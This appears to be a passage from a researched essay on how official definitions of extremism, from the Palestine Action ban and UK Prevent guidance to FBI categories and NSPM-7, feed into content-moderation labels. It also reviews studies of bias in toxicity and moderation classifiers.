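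Ammori's historical comparison failed, but she won the case on other grounds. The judges found that very few of the group's actions amounted to terrorism and that ordinary criminal law already covered them, with sentences of up to life imprisonment for the most serious charges. They therefore found it disproportionate to impose a ban that restricted the speech and assembly of peaceful supporters. They also found that Cooper had departed from her own published policy by counting the practical advantages of a ban in its favour. The ban stayed in force while the government appealed.

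On 15 June 2026, in *Ammori v SSHD* (2026), five Court of Appeal judges reversed the earlier ruling. They held that Cooper could consider the practical benefits of a ban, which would hamper recruitment and fundraising in ways that prosecuting individuals could not. They also gave her more latitude on national security, while accepting that her decision "may have been borderline". They acknowledged that banning a group whose main aim was to damage property was unusual, and officials had told Cooper that they knew of no precedent. The judges also accepted that many law-abiding people might keep quiet about Palestine for fear of committing an offence.

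Much of the disagreement between the two courts is about which actions to count. When the High Court judged the scale of the threat, it weighed only the terrorist actions, which were three of 385, or less than 1%. The Court of Appeal weighed everything the group did and gave particular importance to signs of escalation. Officials had reported 158 actions since August 2024, of which 28, or about 18%, caused significant damage. Neither percentage measures danger very well, because a group that planted bombs could still have a low percentage if it also handed out thousands of leaflets.

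### The comparison with the suffragettes

In the appeal, Ammori's lawyers wrote that suffragettes, anti-apartheid activists and opponents of the Iraq war had inspired Palestine Action's founders. The Court of Appeal quoted Lord Hoffmann's remark that history had vindicated the suffragettes, then ruled that Palestine Action had "little or nothing in common" with them. The judges wrote that it was a covert organisation, not one "like the suffragettes operating transparently in the open".

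That description fits the women who broke windows in March 1912 and did not try to run, but not the arson and bombing campaign that followed, much of which the women carried out in secret. Even June Purvis's defence of them does not depend on their having acted openly. Elsewhere in the judgment, the Court of Appeal explains that a terrorist organisation needs an overt side to claim responsibility and a covert side to attack before the police can stop it. The Women's Social and Political Union (WSPU) of 1913, whose newspaper reported attacks by unnamed members, fits that account fairly well. The judges, like Lord Hoffmann, had in mind a gentler WSPU than the one historians describe.

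Correcting the history doesn't win the case for Ammori, though. If the WSPU resembled Palestine Action, a Home Secretary with today's powers could have banned it. People who think that would have been an outrage have a reason to oppose the ban on Palestine Action. But it is also reasonable to think that a government may ban an organisation whose members leave bombs on commuter trains, even if women should have had the vote. Someone with that view can accept both the comparison and the ban on Palestine Action, or oppose the ban because sledgehammers in a warehouse endanger fewer strangers than a bomb.

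The comparison is also weaker because Palestine Action's British supporters can vote and Emmeline Pankhurst could not. Hoffmann's advice to rely on the democratic process therefore applies more strongly to them than it did to her. But they act on behalf of Palestinians, who have no vote in Britain and so can't follow that advice, much as free abolitionists acted on behalf of enslaved people.

Neither court decided whether Palestine Action is right about Elbit. The Court of Appeal said that even if Israel's alleged violations were proved, Elbit's complicity would be "a matter of great contention". The judges also rejected the government's claim that no support for the group is protected as free speech. They reasoned that many of the group's aims, such as opposing genocide, don't attack anyone's rights.

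Ammori also complained of unequal treatment. An animal rights group had caused about £1 million of damage in a campaign to close a life sciences building, and no Home Secretary had banned it. The Court of Appeal answered that the cases were not comparable, because officials had never assessed that group as being concerned in terrorism and its activities had ended in 2014. That answer was enough in law, but it is less convincing as evidence of neutrality, because bias could affect which groups officials choose to assess.

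### Arrests over placards

The largest group of people arrested under the ban are protesters who have damaged nothing and who, since July 2025, have held signs that read "I oppose genocide. I support Palestine Action." The High Court put the number of arrests at more than 2,000. The Supreme Court later heard that there had been more than 3,000, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). Defend Our Juries, which organises the protests, counts about 4,200, as reported in Al-Monitor's *UK government defends Palestine Action ban in Supreme Court* (2026). In June 2026 more than 700 cases were pending in the criminal courts of England and Wales, and many more people were waiting to learn whether prosecutors would charge them.

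These protesters fit the judges' definition of civil disobedience much better than Palestine Action does, since they break the law openly, peacefully and in front of the police. The High Court gave their arrests little weight in assessing how far the ban restricts free speech, reasoning that they knew or should have known what the sign meant. The judges called the protests "calculated action", a fair description that would also fit a sit-in at a segregated lunch counter.

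National police guidance is meant to separate support for the organisation from support for its cause. People may chant "free Gaza", call for Elbit to be shut down or say that the ban is wrong, so arresting them for any of these would be a factual error. Arresting someone for the placard follows the rule, so anyone who thinks the arrest unjust has to argue that the ban, or the offence of displaying support, is a rule error. A classifier trained on these arrests would treat thousands of peaceful sign-holders as examples of support for terrorism.

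### The appeal to the Supreme Court

In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court agreed to consider whether the ban is compatible with the rights to free expression and assembly, but refused to reopen the argument about Cooper's policy (*R (on the application of Ammori) (Appellant) v Secretary of State*, 2026). Five justices heard the case on 4 and 5 November, partly in private.

Ammori's barrister, Raza Husain, asked the court to consider the group's objectives, which he said "were aligned with, rather than abhorrent to liberal democratic values", as The Jewish Chronicle reported. James Eadie, for the Home Office, focused on the group's actions, answering that serious damage to property can be terrorism even without violence or any intent to endanger life.

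Jewish organisations argued on both sides. The Community Security Trust and the Jewish Leadership Council said that activists had attacked Jewish charities and Jewish-owned businesses, and that lifting the ban could encourage antisemitic violence. The Jewish Bloc, which campaigns for Palestinian rights, called the claim that the group had targeted Jews a "fundamental fallacy" and warned against confusing opposition to Israel with antisemitism. Police arrested 27 people outside the building on the first day on suspicion of displaying support for a banned organisation.

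The justices reserved their decision. The UK Supreme Court had listed no judgment by 4 December 2026, and the ban remained in force.

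## Whether official definitions of extremism stay narrow

A detector that judges only methods needs a definition of extremism based only on methods. Terrorism statutes mostly keep to methods, even when they are too broad, as Britain's is. But teachers, police analysts and moderators usually work from ministerial guidance, police handbooks, presidential memoranda and lists of groups rather than statutes. Officials can rewrite most of these without a legislature's approval. Over the past fifteen years, these documents have often been broader than the law behind them, and officials narrowed several only after someone outside government objected.

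### The British definitions of 2011 and 2024

In 2011 the British government defined extremism in its strategy for Prevent, the programme meant to stop people from being drawn into terrorism. The version revised in 2015, quoted by the law firm Withers (2024), covered "vocal or active opposition to our fundamental values". Those values included respect for other people's religions, personal freedom, democracy and the rule of law. The definition also covered calls for the death of British soldiers. Because vocal opposition was enough, a lecturer who argued that democracy was a mistake could qualify as an extremist without threatening anyone.

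The UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* (2024) replaced that wording. Extremism now means promoting or advancing an ideology "based on violence, hatred or intolerance" with at least one of three aims:

- to negate or destroy other people's fundamental rights and freedoms
- to undermine, overturn or replace Britain's liberal parliamentary democracy and democratic rights
- to intentionally create a permissive environment for others to do either of these things.

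The guidance says that merely holding a belief is not extremism, whatever the belief. It also exempts lawful protest, campaigns to change the law, and protest groups that sometimes cause disruption but don't threaten rights or democracy. "Intolerance" means active repression, not just strong dislike. Officials typically look for at least three instances of extreme behaviour within six months, though they may depart from this standard.

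This definition is still in use. In February 2026 the Home Office minister Lord Hanson told peers that the government had no plans to change it (Parallel Parliament, *Counter-Extremism Strategy Debate*, 2026). He called it "statutory", but withdrew the word when another peer queried it. The definition applies to England and helps departments decide which groups to meet, fund or give a platform to, but fitting it is not in itself a crime.

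The change would have helped Emmeline Pankhurst. She incited a meeting to rebellion, so she was plainly a vocal opponent of the rule of law. But she wanted women to be able to vote in parliamentary elections, not to abolish those elections, and it is hard to describe votes for women as an ideology based on hatred.

John Brown is a harder case because even a definition based on rights depends on which rights the law recognises at the time. One behaviour on the 2024 list is using or excusing violence against a group to stop its members exercising their "legally defined rights and freedoms". The guidance was written with modern human rights in mind, but Virginia law in 1859 gave people the right to own slaves, so a Virginian version of the clause would have covered Brown's raid and probably Garrison's speech defending him.

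Parts of the 2024 definition also reach well beyond violence, including consistently associating with extremists without challenging them and refusing to repudiate one's past behaviour. In *Extremists ‘negate the fundamental rights and freedoms of others’* (2024), Humanists UK welcomed some aspects of the definition but called other parts "broad, vague, and potentially arbitrary".

The consequences of a definition can also grow while its wording stays the same. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, adopted the new wording in its own guidance the month it appeared, as Withers notes. In March 2026 the government announced plans to create powers to close extremist charities and to monitor extremism in universities more closely, according to PoliticsHome's *Government Announces New Social Cohesion Strategy*. Mohammed Abdul Aziz, who directs a Muslim community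 trust, told Middle East Eye that the plan "feels like the discredited Prevent strategy on steroids". If those powers rely on the 2024 definition, it will be used to help decide which charities to close, although it was meant to guide ministers on whom to meet.

Many people who report others to Prevent have even less guidance. The Home Office told MPs in June 2026 that ideology "is not mandatory for a Prevent referral" (quoted in Beyond the Vote, 2026). Rights & Security International's *RSI reveals that Prevent guidance on 'ideology' is missing* reports that the department had given referrers specific guidance on only two types of concern: incels, and a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks. Those two account for under a tenth of referrals. A teacher worried about "Hindutva extremism", a category for Hindu nationalism, has to rely on general training. The campaign group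 fears that such gaps invite biased referrals. The missing guidance makes bias easier, but it doesn't prove that any referrals were biased.

### A police guide and an FBI category

In January 2020 the *Guardian* revealed that counter-terrorism police in south-east England had included Extinction Rebellion in a guide to extremist groups. The climate group blocks roads and bridges but is committed to nonviolence. According to Hudson's *Extinction Rebellion*, the guide was meant to help teachers spot students who might be involved, and it also covered neo-Nazi and Islamist terror groups. It advised readers to watch for people who spoke in "strong or emotive terms" about subjects such as climate change and pollution. The police withdrew the guide and called the listing an error of judgement.

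Listing Extinction Rebellion may have been correct under the definition then in force. The group asked supporters to break the law and get arrested, and an officer could reasonably read that as active opposition to the rule of law. If so, the error was in the rule, and the 2024 exemption for disruptive protest groups partly corrected it. The advice about emotive language is harder to defend, because it treats concern about pollution as a warning sign whether or not the speaker plans to block a road.

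Other governments have made similar lists. In 2015 an Australian government booklet on violent extremism included a story about "Karen", who attends an environmental protest, gets involved with a radical green group and leaves school to protest in forests. Hudson notes that she, too, appeared in the booklet alongside neo-Nazis.

In August 2017 the FBI's counterterrorism division circulated an assessment titled *Black Identity Extremists Likely Motivated to Target Law Enforcement Officers*, which *Foreign Policy* published that October. In July 2016 one gunman had killed five police officers in Dallas, and ten days later another had killed three in Baton Rouge. The assessment attributed these and several other attacks to people who shared an ideology and were driven by anger at police brutality. Members of the Congressional Black Caucus objected that no such movement existed.

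The category was formally defined partly by method, since it required unlawful force or violence. But its name referred only to identity, and millions of peaceful people shared the grievance it described. An officer who remembered only the name could easily have mistaken a Black Lives Matter march for a sign of danger. The bureau had made a cruder version of this mistake in 1967, when it put Martin Luther King's organisation in a programme against "hate groups".

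In 2019 FBI officials told Congress that the bureau had stopped using the term and had moved such cases into a category for racially motivated violent extremism, which also includes white supremacists. The new name at least mentions violence. But Democratic senators complained that the merger made it harder to see how much effort the FBI was putting into white supremacist attacks, which had killed far more people in recent years.

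### The presidential memorandum of September 2025

The broadest recent example is the US National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which President Trump signed on 25 September 2025. The White House published it as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025). It orders the FBI's joint terrorism task forces to coordinate a national strategy for investigating, prosecuting and disrupting political violence.

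The memorandum mostly cites attacks that nobody disputes. Two weeks before it was issued, a gunman had murdered the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and the day before, another had shot at an immigration enforcement facility in Dallas. The memorandum also cites the 2024 killing of a healthcare executive, two attempts on Trump's life and a plot against a Supreme Court justice. It reports a rise of more than 1,000% in attacks on immigration officers but doesn't give the number of attacks. It argues that organised campaigns are behind the violence, and that investigators should therefore pursue networks and funders as well as attackers.

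The memorandum then describes what these campaigns have in common:

| Beliefs named as "common threads" | Acts named as terrorism priorities |
|---|---|
| Anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism and anti-Christianity | Organised doxing (publishing private details so that others will harass someone) and swatting (sending armed police to someone's home with a false report) |
| Support for overthrowing the US government | Rioting, looting and civil disorder |
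| Extremism on migration, race and gender | Trespass and destruction of property |
| Hostility towards people with traditional American views on family, religion and morality | Assault and threats of violence |

Both columns go beyond the federal statutory definition of domestic terrorism that the memorandum cites. That definition covers crimes that are dangerous to human life and appear intended to intimidate civilians or coerce a government. Trespass rarely endangers life, and Southern police used trespass laws against the black students who sat at segregated lunch counters in 1960. The first column would have covered William Lloyd Garrison, who burned a copy of the Constitution in public in 1854.

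Supporters can answer that the memorandum orders agents to investigate crimes and mentions beliefs only to explain why people commit them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Develops New Strategy to Counter Domestic Terrorism* (2025) describes the target as violence and intimidation that aim to suppress lawful activity. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) concludes that the memorandum creates no new legal authority, although it "signals the aggressive use of existing statutes in a new context".

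That answer is less convincing for the instruction that the attorney general issue guidance identifying the "recurrent motivations, or other indicia" of violent organisations, so that officials can find and prevent potential violence. Agents who follow this guidance will look for motives before they have found a crime. A programmer could also turn it into a list of features for a classifier, which would score critics of capitalism higher than its defenders.

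The named beliefs also come from one side of politics. The memorandum's list of attacks omits the June 2025 murder of Melissa Hortman, a Democratic legislator in Minnesota, though there would be good reason to include it in a neutral policy against assassins.

The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use "Domestic Terrorism" to Target Nonprofits and Activists* (2025) argues that NSPM-7, a presidential memorandum, adds charities and activists to a growing list of people the president calls "the enemy within". The memorandum directs the Treasury to guide banks on reporting suspicious payments. A donor may stop giving once a bank reports a payment, so investigators can harm these groups without winning a case.

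On 4 December 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi sent prosecutors and police instructions for carrying out the presidential memorandum, according to the Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum*. In an article collected under Techdirt's *Radical extremism*, the political scientist Melinda Haas writes that Bondi then ordered agencies to review five years of files on antifa. Haas adds that the FBI set up a centre to oversee investigations of left-wing movements and began working with the tax authorities to investigate non-profit groups.

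The best-known prosecution concerns an armed confrontation at the Prairieland immigration detention centre in Texas on 4 July 2025, in which someone shot and wounded a police officer. In June 2026 judges sentenced eight defendants whom prosecutors tied to a "North Texas Antifa Cell", one of them to 100 years. According to Techdirt, others who never fired a weapon received decades under terrorism sentencing guidelines. The Justice Department has also brought a case against 15 people in Minnesota.

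The Prairieland case is weak evidence that the government punishes beliefs, because any rule based on methods would cover shooting a police officer, and the shooting happened before Trump signed the memorandum. The other defendants' sentences deserve more scrutiny. A neutral rule can punish people who knowingly help a gunman, but only with proof of what each one knew and did, and shared politics is poor evidence of either.

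On 16 July 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio hosted representatives of more than 65 countries at a Ministerial on the Resurgence of Political Terrorism. According to Techdirt, Rubio told them that antifa networks share infrastructure across borders and accused Iran and Cuba of helping to fund them, without offering evidence. The White House called the meeting the start of an "unprecedented global offensive" against radical left terrorism. If other governments adopt the American category, technology companies will face the same label in several countries.

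### "Anti-tech violent extremism"

American police have also begun to use the category "anti-tech violent extremism", which appears in no public FBI or Homeland Security document. Android Authority's *Anti-AI activism might land you on a law enforcement watchlist* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation by Daniel Boguslaw into internal papers on the subject. One, from New York, warned that rapid adoption of AI might fuel large protests that "devolve into civil unrest". Another, from an intelligence centre in northern Virginia, listed observing and photographing AI data centres as suspicious activity. A saboteur might well photograph a data centre, but so might a journalist or a neighbour preparing for a planning meeting.

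WIRED obtained more than 1,000 pages of these reports and presented the effort as following NSPM-7, according to Information for Practice's *US Law Enforcement Warns of ‘Anti-Tech Extremism’ as AI Hatred Grows*. A similar bulletin from Philadelphia, dated 4 December 2025, devoted about three of its 13 pages to threats to data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which could not independently verify the document, quoted a critic who called it an effort to "demonize community opposition" to data centres.

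Unlike the FBI's 2017 category, this one has the word "violent" in its name, but the activities listed under it as suspicious are legal and common. When officers file reports on those activities, ordinary opponents of a data centre end up in the same records as possible attackers.

### How an official list becomes a software label

A government can influence a classifier without contacting the people who build it. It bans a group or puts it on a terrorist list, and a platform adds the group's name to its policy on dangerous organisations. Moderators then remove posts that praise the group, and developers use those decisions as training examples. If a company also adds a hash of one of the group's videos to GIFCT's shared database, the label reaches other platforms too. An engineer may end up with thousands of labelled examples without knowing which official made the original decision, or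 why.

York (2022), in *The moderation of extremist content is prone to error, causing real-world harm*, points out that the American, European and UN lists differ substantially. Because most large platforms are subject to American law, they tend to adopt American classifications everywhere. They also restrict more than the law requires. Sanctions prevent American platforms from hosting Iran's Revolutionary Guards, for instance, but no law stops a user from discussing the Guards' merits.

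Errors can spread along the same route. In 2017 an Emirati journalist posted a picture of the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah with a rainbow Pride flag laid over it. Facebook removed it, although its rules allowed satire. The group Syrian Archive counted at least 206,077 videos documenting human rights violations that became unavailable on YouTube between 2011 and May 2019. We can't tell from that total how many were removed under a terrorism rule. Still, York is right that one mistaken entry in a shared database can affect many sites. GIFCT sends matches to human reviewers, which limits the damage if the reviewers don't simply trust the match.

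An official designation can also affect what platforms allow even when it has no basis in law. Techdirt explains that American law lets the secretary of state designate foreign terrorist organisations but gives the president no power to designate domestic ones. Trump designated antifa anyway, and Meta afterwards tightened its treatment of posts that contain the word, possibly because of the designation.

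Lists also go out of date. The Pentagon's 1988 guide to terrorist groups included the African National Congress. A platform that used the guide to label training examples would have labelled praise for Nelson Mandela as support for terrorism. Removing the ANC from the list in 1990, when Mandela left prison, would not have relabelled those examples or retrained a classifier that had learned from them. The same problem would arise if the UK Supreme Court overturned the ban on Palestine Action.

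### Monitoring the critics of Prevent

Officials can also collect information about people for criticising a counter-extremism programme. Smith (2026), in *Government monitoring X for people who publicly criticise Prevent*, describes Home Office documents about the Prevent Standards and Compliance Unit, which handles complaints about Prevent. Rights & Security International released the documents on 25 September. Between March 2024 and February 2025 the unit recorded 77 "observations" about critics, mostly from X. It also recorded articles from the *Guardian* and the *Telegraph*, and posts from or about organisations such as the anti-racist group Hope Not Hate.

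The unit filed these as "open-source complaints" and tried to verify the claims in them. This may be innocent, since a complaints unit ought to notice public complaints. Seventy-seven in a year is also a small number, and nothing in the disclosure shows that officials treated the critics as extremists. It is unclear whether they used automated tools.

But the people in the file had complained to their followers and had not asked the government to store their posts. The Home Office refused to release the documents until the campaign group appealed to the information regulator. If the unit wanted only to improve Prevent, it could have kept the criticism and deleted the names.

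### Does Anthropic monitor anti-AI activists?

Companies watch their critics as well. On 10 September 2026, the news site Cybernews reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was building a surveillance system to monitor anti-AI activists and that it lists activism as a "global threat" (Krištopaitytė, 2026). The story came from an investigation in *The American Prospect* by Boguslaw, who also wrote the WIRED report on anti-tech extremism, so the two reports shouldn't count as independent confirmation of a trend.

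Anthropic's *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, a job advertisement, does list activism among the "global threats including geopolitical instability, terrorism, crime, activism" and several other things that the hire would track. It doesn't limit activism to the violent or unlawful kind. The security team's stated purpose is to protect staff, buildings and operations, but Anthropic's *Protective Intelligence Specialist* adds the company's reputation, which even a peaceful march can damage.

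Anthropic staff have also described watching protests. In a podcast, a security manager recalled that Samdesk, an outside risk-detection firm, had warned the company that organisers had moved a protest to an earlier time. The company used the hour's notice to take an executive into a hotel through a service entrance. Another manager spoke of moving towards "predictive and preventative threat engagement". Anthropic told the *Wall Street Journal* that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process".

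Anthropic does monitor protests and keep track of some individuals. The quoted statements don't show that it selects people for opposing AI or has built a system to find them. Boguslaw's term "pre-crime" hardly fits avoiding a crowd outside a hotel. The person-of-interest process is more worrying, because the company's statement doesn't define what counts as concerning. Boguslaw wrote that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment, while Ulaş (2026) reported in *Yapay Zekâ Devinden Tartışma Yaratan Hamle* that the company rejects the allegations.

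In one case, Anthropic reported a man to San Francisco police after he told Claude that he had bought a semi-automatic rifle and had the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man later told a newspaper that he had been joking. A method-based rule would flag that message regardless of his views on AI. Anthropic then cited internal policy and refused to show police the messages, which made it harder for officers to judge whether he was serious.

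Governments can now use general-purpose AI to build much more intrusive systems. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that people had misused its models for "surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents". Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) says the users included people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran. In Mali, a single consultant working for the security authorities used Claude to create a system that collects mobile phone data. A government that can do this with one consultant doesn't need a platform's cooperation and can use whatever definition of extremism it likes.

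### Who gets a definition narrowed

Some official definitions of extremism have become narrower. The 2024 British wording is tighter than the old one, the police withdrew their guide, the FBI dropped its category, and Meta narrowed its ban on praise. A British police database on domestic extremism held records of protests that John Catt, an elderly peace campaigner, had attended between 2005 and 2009. Many of the protests were at an arms factory in Brighton. Catt had no convictions for offences at protests. In *Catt v the United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping the records violated his right to privacy.

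Having to write a definition into law can also stop it from spreading. In 2015 and 2016 the British government promised a bill against extremism but never introduced one, partly because nobody could produce a definition precise enough for a court to apply. The looser wording stayed in guidance, which doesn't have to be as precise.

The police guide and the FBI category both became public, and the people they described had allies who could complain. Extinction Rebellion had many supporters, and black Americans had members of Congress to speak for them. A small, unpopular group is less likely to get its name removed, even if its case is equally good. The known cases may also make the system look better at correcting itself than it is, since people can't complain about a category that never becomes public.

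## What classifiers react to in the language of dissent

A narrow definition of extremism protects dissenters only if the software applies it. A program meant to flag threats may instead learn to flag anger, certain subjects or the names of certain groups, because these often appeared alongside threats in its training examples. Dissenters are often angry and usually talk about groups, so such a program would flag many of them who threaten nobody.

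Most of the evidence comes from classifiers built for related tasks. A toxicity classifier estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude, insulting or otherwise unpleasant. A hate-speech classifier is meant to detect attacks on people because of their race, religion, sex or a similar characteristic. When Pankhurst told her audience to break windows, she insulted nobody and attacked no race or religion, so both classifiers could correctly give that line a low score, but an extremism classifier that did the same would have missed a call for property damage.

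The error rate of a toxicity classifier therefore can't be used as the error rate of an extremism classifier. But developers build all three kinds of program in much the same way, often on the same language models, so a weakness in one is a good reason to look for it in the others. If a toxicity classifier can't distinguish a judge who quotes a racist law from someone who supports it, an extremism classifier may confuse a reporter who quotes a manifesto with its author.

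### Toxicity scores for civil rights judgments

The closest historical test used text written by judges rather than protesters. In *Pile of Law*, Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) collected about 256 gigabytes of legal text and ran four toxicity filters on US Supreme Court opinions. Developers use such filters to remove offensive text before training a language model.

For each opinion since 1875, the researchers ranked the sentences by score and took the one at the 97.5th percentile, to get a highly rated sentence while ignoring the few most extreme ones. They averaged these scores by year, separately for civil rights cases and all others. The civil rights average rose from the late 1940s, when the court was beginning to dismantle official segregation. In *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools, the 97.5th-percentile sentence scored 0.535 on Perspective,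 a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit.

That number means that about one sentence in forty in *Brown* scored at least 0.535, not that *Brown* as a whole did. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would remove those sentences, and one with a threshold of 0.6 would keep most or all of them.

Henderson and colleagues suggest that many of the opinions scored high because they quoted or mentioned racist laws before striking them down. They give the scores of three sentences:

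| Case | Content of the sentence | profanity-check | Perspective | Detoxify | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hunter v. Erickson* (1969) | Discrimination is not something the majority needs protecting from | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| *Loving v. Virginia* (1967) | Wording of a ban on interracial marriage, which the court struck down | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857) | A black descendant of slaves is not a citizen | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

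A developer who used ToxiGen with a threshold of 0.6 would delete the two sentences from decisions against discrimination and keep the one from *Dred Scott*, probably the most notorious racist ruling in American history. Each of the other three filters would keep the *Hunter* sentence. The score for *Loving* is easier to defend because the sentence quotes a racist law, and people disagree about whether quoting such language counts as toxic.

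Adding context lowers the scores, sometimes because the surrounding text hides an offensive sentence. The researchers took the 5,000 sentences that ToxiGen rated most toxic and added the two sentences before and after each one. The scores fell by about 56 points out of 100 on average. One example is from Justice Harlan's dissent in *Plessy v. Ferguson*, the 1896 decision that upheld segregated railway carriages. Harlan defended black passengers partly by complaining that Chinese people, whom he called a race too different for citizenship, could sit where black citizens could not. The offensive sentence scored 0.78 by itself, but the whole passage scored 0.03. Later generations accepted Harlan's main argument but rejected what he wrote about the Chinese. A filter that scored only the whole passage would have missed the insult. A long speech could similarly get a low score even if it included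 a call to break windows.

Judges write formally and with the authority of the state, so these results don't show how a filter would score a protester's call to action. Developers also trained the filters mainly on modern online text, so the opinions differed from the training data. Scores from Perspective and profanity-check agreed poorly on the oldest opinions and better on recent ones. The study does show that writing against racism can score as toxic because it has to describe racism.

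### The Declaration of Independence and other old texts

In 2018 the *Liberty County Vindicator*, a small Texas newspaper, posted the Declaration of Independence on Facebook in instalments before the Fourth of July. The first nine appeared without trouble, although the Declaration asserts the right of a people to abolish their government. Facebook then removed the tenth as hate speech. The paper's managing editor, Casey Stinnett, suspected that the phrase "merciless Indian Savages" had triggered the removal. Facebook soon restored the post and apologised.

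If Stinnett was right, the system flagged an insult to Native Americans and not a justification of armed revolution. That is how a hate-speech rule is supposed to work, but Facebook said the removal was a mistake because the post did not break its rules. An extremism classifier might instead have flagged the passage about abolishing governments.

Tests on larger collections of old documents show more superficial problems. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) ran an existing toxicity classifier on samples from a collection of out-of-copyright books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. The classifier tended to score texts with many capital letters higher. It also gave too much weight to words such as "fear" and "army", which often appear in violent passages but are harmless in most others. Capitals alone could have raised the score of this line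 from the first issue of Garrison's newspaper in 1831: "I will not retreat a single inch—AND I WILL BE HEARD."

The researchers then asked language models to rate excerpts from 0 to 3 for violence and four kinds of prejudice. They told the models to give an objective mention of violence a 0 and a call for violence a 3, but the models were generally very sensitive to any description of a violent event. Someone reporting how police beat suffragettes on Black Friday, for example, would describe violence without calling for it. Most ratings above 0 were 1s, though, and at most about 3% of texts in any collection received a 3 on any scale. A developer who acted only on ratings of 3 would avoid most of these mistakes.

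### Group names and political subjects

Researchers can test whether a group's name affects a score by changing only the name in a sentence. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) did this with seven systems: two dedicated moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, four general-purpose language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective.

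Each hateful test sentence combined the word "all" or "some", one of 125 group names, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, a call to act against the group. There were 958,500 of these sentences, plus almost 380,000 positive and neutral ones. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 on Perspective to 0.943 on Mistral's moderation service. For hostile sentences about "woke people", the averages ranged from 0.417 on OpenAI's service to 0.943 on Mistral's. These two services disagree less than the scores suggest, because OpenAI's starts flagging at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63.

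The positive sentences reveal more about what a system reacts to. Most systems scored praise without slurs below 0.02 on average. But Mistral's service gave more than 0.99 to praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave 0.03. Mistral's service seems to have reacted to the group's name, and OpenAI's to what the sentence expressed about the group.

The right score depends on the rule being enforced. Meta bans praise for white supremacist groups, so a high score would be correct under its rule, even though the sentence attacks nobody. But a classifier that relies on a group's name can wrongly flag people who mention the group without praising it. In 1913, a system that had learned to treat "WSPU" as a danger sign could have flagged Millicent Fawcett for condemning the group's bombs.

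In the same study, hostile sentences about groups defined by an interest, such as animal rights activists, averaged 0.50, compared with 0.82 for groups defined by sexual orientation. This gap is to be expected, because hate-speech systems mainly protect people for characteristics like race and sexuality. A platform could therefore flag an angry campaigner's posts more readily than the abuse she receives.

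The sentences were artificial and in English, and companies have since replaced most of the models. The published averages combine insults with calls to action, but a method-based rule has to separate the two. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, the researchers are now studying whether the systems respond differently when a sentence incites violence.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, used real text instead. They ran five moderation services on about 568,000 items, some of them comments and tweets and others mostly film and television summaries. They looked only at items that should have passed, and calculated for each of nine identity groups:

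suppression = false-positive rate for text about the group ÷ false-positive rate for all text

A value of 2 means a service flags harmless text about the group twice as often as harmless text in general. For services that give only scores, the researchers compared median scores in the same way. On comments and tweets, OpenAI's highest value was 2.19, for text about non-Christian religions. Google's highest value was only 1.20 there, but 3.58 on the other material. Perspective did best across both types, with a highest value of 1.58, for comments and tweets about LGBT people. On comments and tweets, the highest values for both Claude and Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model, were for text about white people, so minorities were not the only people affected.

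The researchers also read 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring harmless items per service from each type of material. An item could belong to several categories.

| Service | Comments and tweets that were political, out of 50 | Summaries and similar text that were violent, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 42 | 29 |
| Claude | 35 | 32 |
| Llama Guard | 26 | 11 |
| Google | 25 | 30 |
| Perspective | 6 | 24 |

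People often argue about politics in comment sections, so some of these errors would be political even if a service ignored the subject. Proebsting and colleagues don't report how much of the correctly passed text was political, and they counted any mention of a political figure, system or ideology as political. Google's service has a category for politics, so some of its high scores may reflect its design. Still, Perspective's errors on the same collection were rarely political, so a classifier's mistakes don't have to fall mainly on political argument. But Perspective scores only toxicity, and it made other mistakes, such as scoring text with swearing too high.

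The summaries raise the problem of description again. The researchers counted a summary as harmless if the film or programme was rated suitable for teenagers. The 2015 film *Suffragette* had such a rating in the United States, and any proper summary of its plot would have to mention bombs.

Some of the flags the researchers counted as wrong may be correct under a service's own policy. Claude, which they prompted to act as a moderator, flagged about 60% of the harmless comments and tweets, compared with about 20% for OpenAI and Llama Guard. But other people had labelled those comments and tweets for toxicity or hate, and Claude's instructions also covered subjects such as weapons and illegal drugs. A comment labelled harmless could therefore still break the rules Claude was given.

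### Quoting abuse and fighting back

People who oppose an injustice often repeat the language they object to. In April 2022 a British newspaper reported a claim that Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy leader, had crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract Boris Johnson in the House of Commons. On Twitter, both the people who condemned the story and those who enjoyed it had to mention her legs or her sex.

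Dutta and Banducci (2025), in *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, tested whether language models could tell sexist tweets from anti-sexist ones. They collected 1,343 tweets about women MPs around a news story and several political events of 2022. Annotators labelled each tweet sexist, anti-sexist or neither, and five small open models then did the same. The best average F1 across the three labels was only about 54%. The models labelled too many tweets sexist and often treated objections to sexism as harmful. They were about as confident when wrong as when right, so a platform could not have used their confidence to decide which tweets needed a human reviewer.

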